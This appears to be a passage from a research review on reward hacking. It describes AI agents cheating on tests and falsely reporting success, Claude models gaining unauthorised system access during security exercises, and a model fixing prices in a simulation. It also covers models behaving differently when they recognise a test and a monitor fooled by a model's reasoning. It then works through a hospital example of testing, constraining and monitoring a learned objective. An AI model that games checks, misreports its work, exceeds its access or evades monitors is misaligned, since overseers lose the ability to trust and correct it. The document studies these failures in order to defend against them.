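Detected cheating falls by 85 percent, but actual cheating by only 45 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes the same difficulty across AI testing, where scores can improve while the quality they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

Tests before release have already missed serious problems. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic's earlier testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When the company simulated the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent.

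That comparison fits both accounts. The newer models behaved better, but 30 percent is still high. They also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so they might behave better in a real system. They could also behave worse in other settings, since Anthropic researchers note that a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

Several experiments could separate the two accounts.

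- Researchers can score the same work twice, once with the test that the agent faces and once with a stricter test that it can't influence. Hu and colleagues used this method to confirm cheating. If models have really improved, work that passes only the weaker test should become rare.
- Højmark and colleagues' method could show whether a released model still behaves differently when only its beliefs about the grader change. A model that pursues the intended goal should behave in much the same way.
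- A task with no honest solution reveals whether an agent reports failure or invents a success.
- Repeated samples of real sessions, with people reviewing the finished work closely, would show whether cheating falls in ordinary use as fast as it does in tests.

The results so far are evidence that at least the best models now cheat less in the ways researchers look for, but cheating that researchers would miss may not have fallen as much.

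### From code to hospitals, feeds and markets

Nearly all this evidence comes from programming and computer security. The headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the argument for taking it seriously in other fields. Anthropic's experiments support that argument for agents, since training on flawed coding tasks led to misconduct in other kinds of work. The argument applies less well to many of the systems that hospitals, platforms and trading firms already use.

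The model that selected patients for care management only predicted their costs, so it could not tamper with anything, and a more accurate version would have had the same fault. A sepsis policy trained on old records can't tamper with its scorer either, but a stronger learner might be more likely to find a loophole like the one in the lactate formula.

Coding tests are more relevant to an agent that works through many steps and reports on its own work. Such an agent reviewing treatment requests for a company might report that it had read a patient's full record when it had not, much as the coding agent in Zhang's study reported converting a test it had deleted. An agent that tests trading strategies could run many versions and report the one that did best by chance, as the GPT models did with their experiments.

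A low cheating rate is weak evidence that a recommendation feed is working as intended. A recommender that makes its users easier to please does not tamper with the scoring or break any stated rule, so a test that looks for rule-breaking would miss it.

A better understanding of people's intentions also won't resolve conflicts between their aims. If a contractor earns money from denials, a model that understands what the contractor wants may serve it more effectively at patients' expense. A pricing system could understand that its owner wants profit and still collude with a rival. In a business simulation that Anthropic describes, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A model with good judgement might refuse, but only if it weighs the interests of people other than its operator.

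### Reach, speed and autonomy

AISI points out that cheating could have worse consequences even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. The consequences also depend on how companies deploy a system, whatever its objective or skill.

Wider use can increase the number of failures even when the failure rate falls. An agent that fails in 8 percent of 10,000 daily tasks causes 800 failures a day, while a better version that fails in 0.8 percent of 1 million daily tasks causes 8,000. Wider use of one system also makes mistakes more alike. Hospitals that buy the same model will tend to leave out the same kinds of patients, whereas hospitals that each write their own rule for choosing patients will make different mistakes.

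Speed increases the harm done before anyone can respond. A person who reviews 20 treatment requests a day and wrongly refuses 2 percent of them makes 12 mistakes in 30 days. A system with the same error rate that handles 2,000 requests an hour, day and night, makes 28,800 in the same period. In markets, people have much less time to respond. The program that sold futures in May 2010 completed nearly half of its order in 13 minutes.

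Autonomy removes people who might notice a failure. A doctor can reject a strange dose that a sepsis policy recommends, but not one that a system gives directly. Small risks also add up when an agent works without supervision. If it cheats in 0.8 percent of tasks and the tasks are independent, it has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

Companies can use other models to replace some of the lost supervision. Hu and colleagues found that having a model review code let fewer cheating solutions through, although reviewers also rejected some genuine ones. But a model that reviews another's work can make the same mistakes. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the company's security incidents. The monitor missed the most serious one, accepting Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated.

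## Testing an objective before release and watching it afterwards

A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks can't replace evidence that is independent of both, such as what later happens to patients. Deployers have to plan for that evidence before release, because some of it is hard to collect afterwards.

A hypothetical hospital illustrates the steps in order. It has 10,000 patients with long-term illnesses who are overdue for check-ups, and its staff can make 400 calls a week to offer them appointments. The hospital wants a learning system to choose whom to call and what to offer. The reward is one point for each appointment a patient keeps.

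At present, half the calls go to high-need patients, who keep 50 percent of their appointments, and half to low-need patients, who keep 80 percent. Each kept visit prevents 0.10 emergency admissions on average for a high-need patient and 0.01 for a low-need one.

### Write down the goal and what the measure omits

The hospital's goal is to prevent emergency admissions. Its outpatient manager chose kept appointments as the measure because the booking software records them the same day. The measure omits how ill the patient is, what happened at the visit, and how people feel about repeated calls. Zhao recommends recording who chose the objective, whose outcomes count, and which safety rules nobody may break.

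The manager's name matters because the hospital also earns a fee for each visit. If the manager would be happy with many useless visits, the hospital has a conflict of aims that the tests below will not fix.

The first omission is enough to make the reward higher for the worse policy. Calling only low-need patients produces 320 kept visits a week and prevents 3.2 admissions, while calling only high-need patients produces 200 kept visits and prevents 20 admissions. The label check described for the cost-based model would also reveal this fault.

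### Vary the weights

The hospital decides to count a high-need patient's visit as w points, where w is more than 1. A call to a high-need patient then earns 0.5w points on average and a call to a low-need patient earns 0.8, so the system switches to calling high-need patients when w rises above 1.6.

| Weight on a high-need visit | Patients the system calls | Kept visits per week | Admissions prevented per week |
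|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-need | 320 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | Low-need | 320 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | High-need | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | High-need | 200 | 20 |

Raising the weight slightly, from 1.5 to 1.7, replaces every patient on the list. A team that compared only scores could miss this, so it should compare which patients each version would call. The hospital picks a weight of 2, which puts high-need patients first as long as they keep more than 40 percent of their appointments.

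Real patients vary more than this, so the switch would usually be less abrupt. Where people disagree about a trade-off, Zhao suggests showing the range of possible results instead of a single weighted score. Varying the weights can't reveal a problem with something the reward leaves out.

### Train at several strengths

The hospital next trains the system for different lengths of time and, for each, compares the reward with the number of admissions prevented, which is not part of the reward. It estimates admissions using data from a year in which staff chose at random which patients to call. Random selection avoids the bias that hidden differences between patients can cause in off-policy evaluation.

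| Version | Reward per week | Admissions prevented per week |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's current choices | 360 | 11.6 |
| Short training | 380 | 15.8 |
| Medium training | 400 | 20.0 |
| Long training | 720 | 7.2 |

After short or medium training, the system calls more high-need patients. After long training, it learns that these patients keep 90 percent of telephone check-ins, which count as appointments but prevent only 0.02 admissions each. The reward nearly doubles, but the system does less good than the staff did.

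The hospital stops counting telephone check-ins. It should also test versions more capable than the one it plans to release, increasing capability in small steps, because Pan and colleagues found that the true reward can fall suddenly as capability increases. This test takes computing time and needs an outcome measure the hospital can trust. It can reveal only the loopholes that these training runs happened to find.

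### Ask people to beat the reward

People can find other loopholes. The hospital gives the reward formula to a scheduler, a nurse and a patient, and asks how they would earn the most points while doing the least good. The scheduler suggests splitting one visit into three, for a blood test, a weighing and a prescription. If the patient keeps half of those visits, the hospital scores three points on average instead of one.

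The hospital calculates the score for each suggestion, whether or not the system has tried it. It then rewards the system for at most one visit per patient every three months. The drawback is that some patients need to come back sooner, and the system now earns no reward for arranging those visits.

### Run it silently

For eight weeks the system draws up a list each Monday, but staff continue to use their own. Nobody had thought to test whether the system would list fewer patients without a mobile number. They make up 15 percent of the staff's list and 2 percent of the system's, because they are harder to reach and keep only 30 percent of their appointments.

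Nurses also read the records of patients who appear on only one list. They may find that the system lists people the staff overlooked, or that it leaves people out for reasons the records don't show. As in any silent trial, the effect on admissions remains unknown.

### Hard limits and penalties

The hospital could penalise the system for neglecting patients without mobiles, or require it to give them at least 12 percent of calls. Like a trading fine, a penalty doesn't deter a violation that gains more than the penalty takes away. Suppose the hospital wants to limit patients to two calls a week and subtracts half a point for a third. A third call to a high-need patient still raises the system's expected score if it increases the chance of attendance by more than 25 percentage points. If the booking software blocks third calls, the limit holds however large the gain would be.

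Zhao therefore warns against expressing strict clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), from the AI safety research centre CHAI, gives another reason: a system trained with penalties has to estimate which actions will be harmful, and may estimate badly.

A hard limit can block useful actions. Giving 12 percent of calls to patients without mobiles moves 40 calls a week to people who keep fewer appointments, which results in about eight fewer kept visits. The hospital may still want the limit for fairness. Designers also have to identify the danger before they can set a limit, as with position caps in trading. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that using constraints moves the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints.

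### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can guard against unidentified loopholes by penalising the system for departing from current practice, where the proxy originally looked reliable.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure with a quantity called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For a simple list of possible decisions, it is

χ² = sum of (new share)² / (old share) − 1,

where each share is how often a policy makes that decision. Switching entirely to something that staff do in half their calls gives a χ² of 1. Switching entirely to something they do once in 1,000 calls gives 999. The KL divergence, the usual penalty in training chat assistants, rises only from 0.7 to 6.9 between the same two cases, so it discourages rare behaviour less.

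Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under current practice. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with both gains measured in standard deviations under current practice. If the right-hand side is above zero, the new policy is better than the old one. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

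Suppose the hospital had never noticed the problem with telephone check-ins, which staff offer in one call in 1,000. Across the staff's calls, the expected reward has a correlation of 0.96 with the expected number of admissions prevented. Maximising the reward alone still leads to telephone check-ins for everyone, even though that correlation would reassure most designers. The formula sets λ at about 0.03.

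| Policy | χ² | Reward per call | Reward after penalty | Admissions prevented per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's current choices | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 11.6 |
| High-need patients, all in person | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 20.0 |
| High-need patients, 5% by telephone | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 19.4 |
| High-need patients, all by telephone | 999 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 7.2 |

With the penalty, the third policy ranks first. The system still exploits the loophole a little, but it prevents far more admissions than the staff do. The penalty would also discourage a good idea that staff had rarely tried, such as home visits.

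Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in several simulations, including the training of a chat assistant and three settings that Pan and colleagues had used. They reversed the roles in the insulin setting, so that the patient's health was the true reward and the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. The table shows the true reward each policy earned, where higher is better.

| Setting | Trusted policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
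|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four settings. In the traffic and insulin settings, it also achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic setting, it achieved only 11 percent, probably because the best policy was very different from the trusted one.

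What the penalty compares also matters. In the insulin setting, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks close to the trusted one if we compare doses, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in dosing did not improve on the trusted policy. The successful penalty compared how often each policy led to each combination of patient condition and dose.

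Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength in each setting, judged by the true reward. A deployer may be unable to measure that reward, so the reported results may be better than a deployer would get. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that the χ² penalty on conditions and doses worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the known correlation. Their policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' across five settings. Average results were also higher and steadier over a large range of correlations, which is more informative because the method optimises for the worst case. One version of the method shows which features of the reward could do the most damage, so human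 reviewers could check those first. Neither method's guarantee covers decisions that are never made in current practice.

### Optimising less than fully

Another approach is to stop short of the highest-scoring option. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced the quantilizer, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the decisions a trusted policy might make by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q. It is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy to make any given decision. If the trusted policy rarely causes harm, the quantilizer causes at most 1/q times as much on average.

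In the hospital, the quantilizer ranks the kinds of call that staff already make.

| Fraction q | Share of telephone check-ins | Reward per week | Admissions prevented per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the staff) | 0.1% | 360 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 401 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 403 | 19.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 432 | 18.7 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 720 | 7.2 |

A moderate q gets nearly all the benefit here, but the reward keeps rising as q shrinks, so a manager who looks only at the reward would choose the worst setting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The guarantee also weakens when decisions build on one another. With q at 0.1, a particular sequence of three decisions could become 1,000 times as common.

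Quantilizing can sacrifice a lot of performance when the best decisions are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, predicts that limiting the amount of optimisation will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead a system plans during training, which can prevent multi-step reward hacking without hurting performance on short tasks. The loss from quantilizing may be acceptable for a hospital choosing among familiar kinds of call, but it would be harder to accept for a system bought to find treatments that doctors have not thought of.

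### Keep some patients outside the system

Before release, the hospital randomly assigns 2,000 of its 10,000 patients to a control group. Staff still choose whom to call in this group, with the same number of calls per patient as in the rest of the hospital. Anything that affects the whole hospital, such as a bad winter, then affects both groups.

If the system works as well as it did in testing, about 78 of every 1,000 patients it serves will have an emergency admission within six months, compared with 100 of every 1,000 in the control group. The margin of error on the difference is about 15 per 1,000, and would grow to about 19 if the control group were half the size.

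If the system works, leaving 2,000 patients outside it to gather this evidence leads to about 44 extra admissions every six months. That is easy to justify at first, when nobody knows whether the system helps, but harder after a year of good results. The hospital could then shrink the group, but it should keep a smaller one because an objective that works now may fail when conditions change.

| Period | Kept visits per 100 calls by the system | Admissions per 1,000, system | Admissions per 1,000, control |
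|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 50 | 78 | 100 |
| Months 7–12 | 52 | 80 | 101 |
| Months 13–18 | 74 | 96 | 100 |

In month 13 the hospital introduced five-minute nurse visits, which patients are more likely to keep, and the system began to offer them to almost everyone. The earlier tests could not have caught this because the visits did not exist yet. Without a control group, the manager would see attendance rise by 42 percent and might attribute the extra admissions to a bad season.

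### Decide in advance when to stop

The drop in benefit, from 21 admissions per 1,000 to 4, could still be due to chance. Managers who like the system will be tempted to wait, so the hospital needs to write a rule before release. For example, it could return to the staff's lists if kept visits rise by more than 20 percent while the gap in admissions is below 10 per 1,000.

If the system were still preventing 22 admissions per 1,000, the gap would fall below 10 by chance in about 5 percent of six-month periods, compared with about 90 percent if the benefit had disappeared. The rule should also name who can stop the system, so that nobody dismisses a correct warning the way Anthropic's reviewers did.

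Six months is a long time to wait, so the hospital should also watch faster signals. Zhao lists the mix of actions, results for different groups, how often staff override the system, and changes in data quality. In this example, a weekly count of appointment types would have shown the move to nurse visits within a month.

Patients may notice a problem even sooner. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes ways for people affected by a system to report specific experiences, for instance through a follow-up message after each use. With a dozen complaints about pointless visits, the hospital would know where to look. The paper also notes that some groups report more than others, so a lack of complaints from one group is weak evidence that the system serves it well.

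### Detectors and how training can defeat them

Automatic detectors could give quicker warnings. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one, usually a smaller model that people have checked. At regular intervals, the detector measures how differently the two policies would act in the same situation, then combines the differences into a score. The team judged the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50 percent for guessing.

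| Task and flaw in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, narrow scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong concept | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 88.1% |

The same method ranged from 89 percent on one task to slightly worse than guessing on another. In the pandemic setting, the bad policies may have differed from the trusted one only at a few moments, and averaging would hide this. The two columns also use slightly different measures of difference. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the figures are rough. A deployer facing a new task would not know which detector to trust.

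A large difference also doesn't mean a policy is bad. In the hospital, calling only high-need patients differs greatly from current practice and is a big improvement. These detectors are best used to choose what people should examine.

When developers add the detector's score to the reward, as Byrd did with the spoofing detector, training favours bad behaviour that the detector misses. For example, if the hospital penalised visits shorter than ten minutes, the system could learn to book eleven-minute visits that achieve just as little. Pan and colleagues note that a detector used this way has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

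*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models whose reward comes from an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. The training record contains the answers and the checker's verdicts. The paper proves that no detector can tell from this record alone whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because the record looks the same in both cases.

In one experiment, a small model had to replace a series of digits according to rules, but the checker checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers then audited a quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to make the errors they found less likely. The share of correct answers rose to 95.2 percent, close to the 97.2 percent from auditing every accepted answer. The task included a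 hint with the correct last two digits, which made cheating easy, and the audits never made mistakes.

In the hospital's audit, a nurse reads the notes from some of the kept visits and judges whether each visit was useful. Checking a quarter of the 200 visits each week means reading 50 sets of notes. At ten minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours, but it provides information that the booking software doesn't have.

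If the system is a language model, the operator may also be able to intervene while it runs. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes deciding to cheat from refusing to. Their software capped the activity whenever it went too far towards cheating. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, this cut the cheating rate from 27 percent to 3 percent or less. The model still solved about as many of the tasks it could solve honestly.

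Giving the model written principles against cheating cut the rate to 2 percent. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to weaken over long tasks, but they did not show that the cap lasts better. They tested only one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and used another model to label the cheating. They also kept their monitor out of training, because a model trained against it can learn to hide its internal activity. A hospital that rents a model from a vendor usually can't see this activity, so it would have to ask the vendor to monitor it.

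### Reward Reports

All this work is easy to lose when staff leave or the vendor updates the software. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for recording it. A Reward Report has six sections: basic details of the system, what it optimises and why, whom it affects, how it works, how its designers tested it, and how they will maintain it.

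The document is more useful than an ordinary technical description because it lists the measures that the designers watch but keep out of the reward, with their reasons. It also includes a changelog and a list of events that require a new review. The hospital's changelog entry for month 18 might read: "Five-minute nurse visits no longer count. Attendance rose 42 percent with almost no improvement in admissions. Staff lists are in use until retesting."

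There is little evidence that deployers use Reward Reports. The published examples come from the people who proposed the reports, and cover a game-playing system, a film recommender, a simulated traffic system and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The BlenderBot 3 report is the most realistic because Meta's designers helped with it. CHAI describes two events in 2022 where the proposers presented the idea, and participants at one of them drafted examples. None of this shows that a company kept a report up to date for years, or that a report prevented any harm.

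*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) expresses the hope that such documents will eventually become part of certifying systems for particular fields, and that regulators will read them. Zhao proposes a similar "evidence card" for healthcare that lists every part of the reward, who chose it, how the policy changes with different weights, and how far testing has gone. A hospital could use either format. Both depend on honest entries, and a company can complete either one while concealing problems.

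### What an outside reviewer should look for

An outside reviewer should therefore ask for things that are difficult to produce after the event.

| Ask for | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Has a date before training, a named author and a list of omissions | Restates the reward in other words |
| Weight tests | Show whom each version would select | Show only scores |
| Strength tests | Include versions stronger than the released one and an outcome outside the reward | Cover only the released version |
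| Attempts to beat the reward | List each trick, its score and the response | Report that nobody found anything |
| Hard limits | Come with a log of blocked actions | Turn out to be penalties |
| Control group | Drawn by lot before release and still running | Replaced by a comparison with last year |
| Stopping rule | Has a date before release and names who can act | Leaves the decision to later judgement |

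The reviewer can also pick a few high-scoring cases at random and ask a professional in the field whether each was a success. At the hospital, reviewing ten five-minute visits this way would have been enough to raise doubts.

Zhao asks developers to record the policies they rejected and the conditions that would make the chosen one unacceptable. A team that never rejected a version probably didn't test very hard. If the records show that managers knew admissions were no longer falling but kept the reward because visits brought in fees, the testing worked and the problem is the hospital's conflicting aims.
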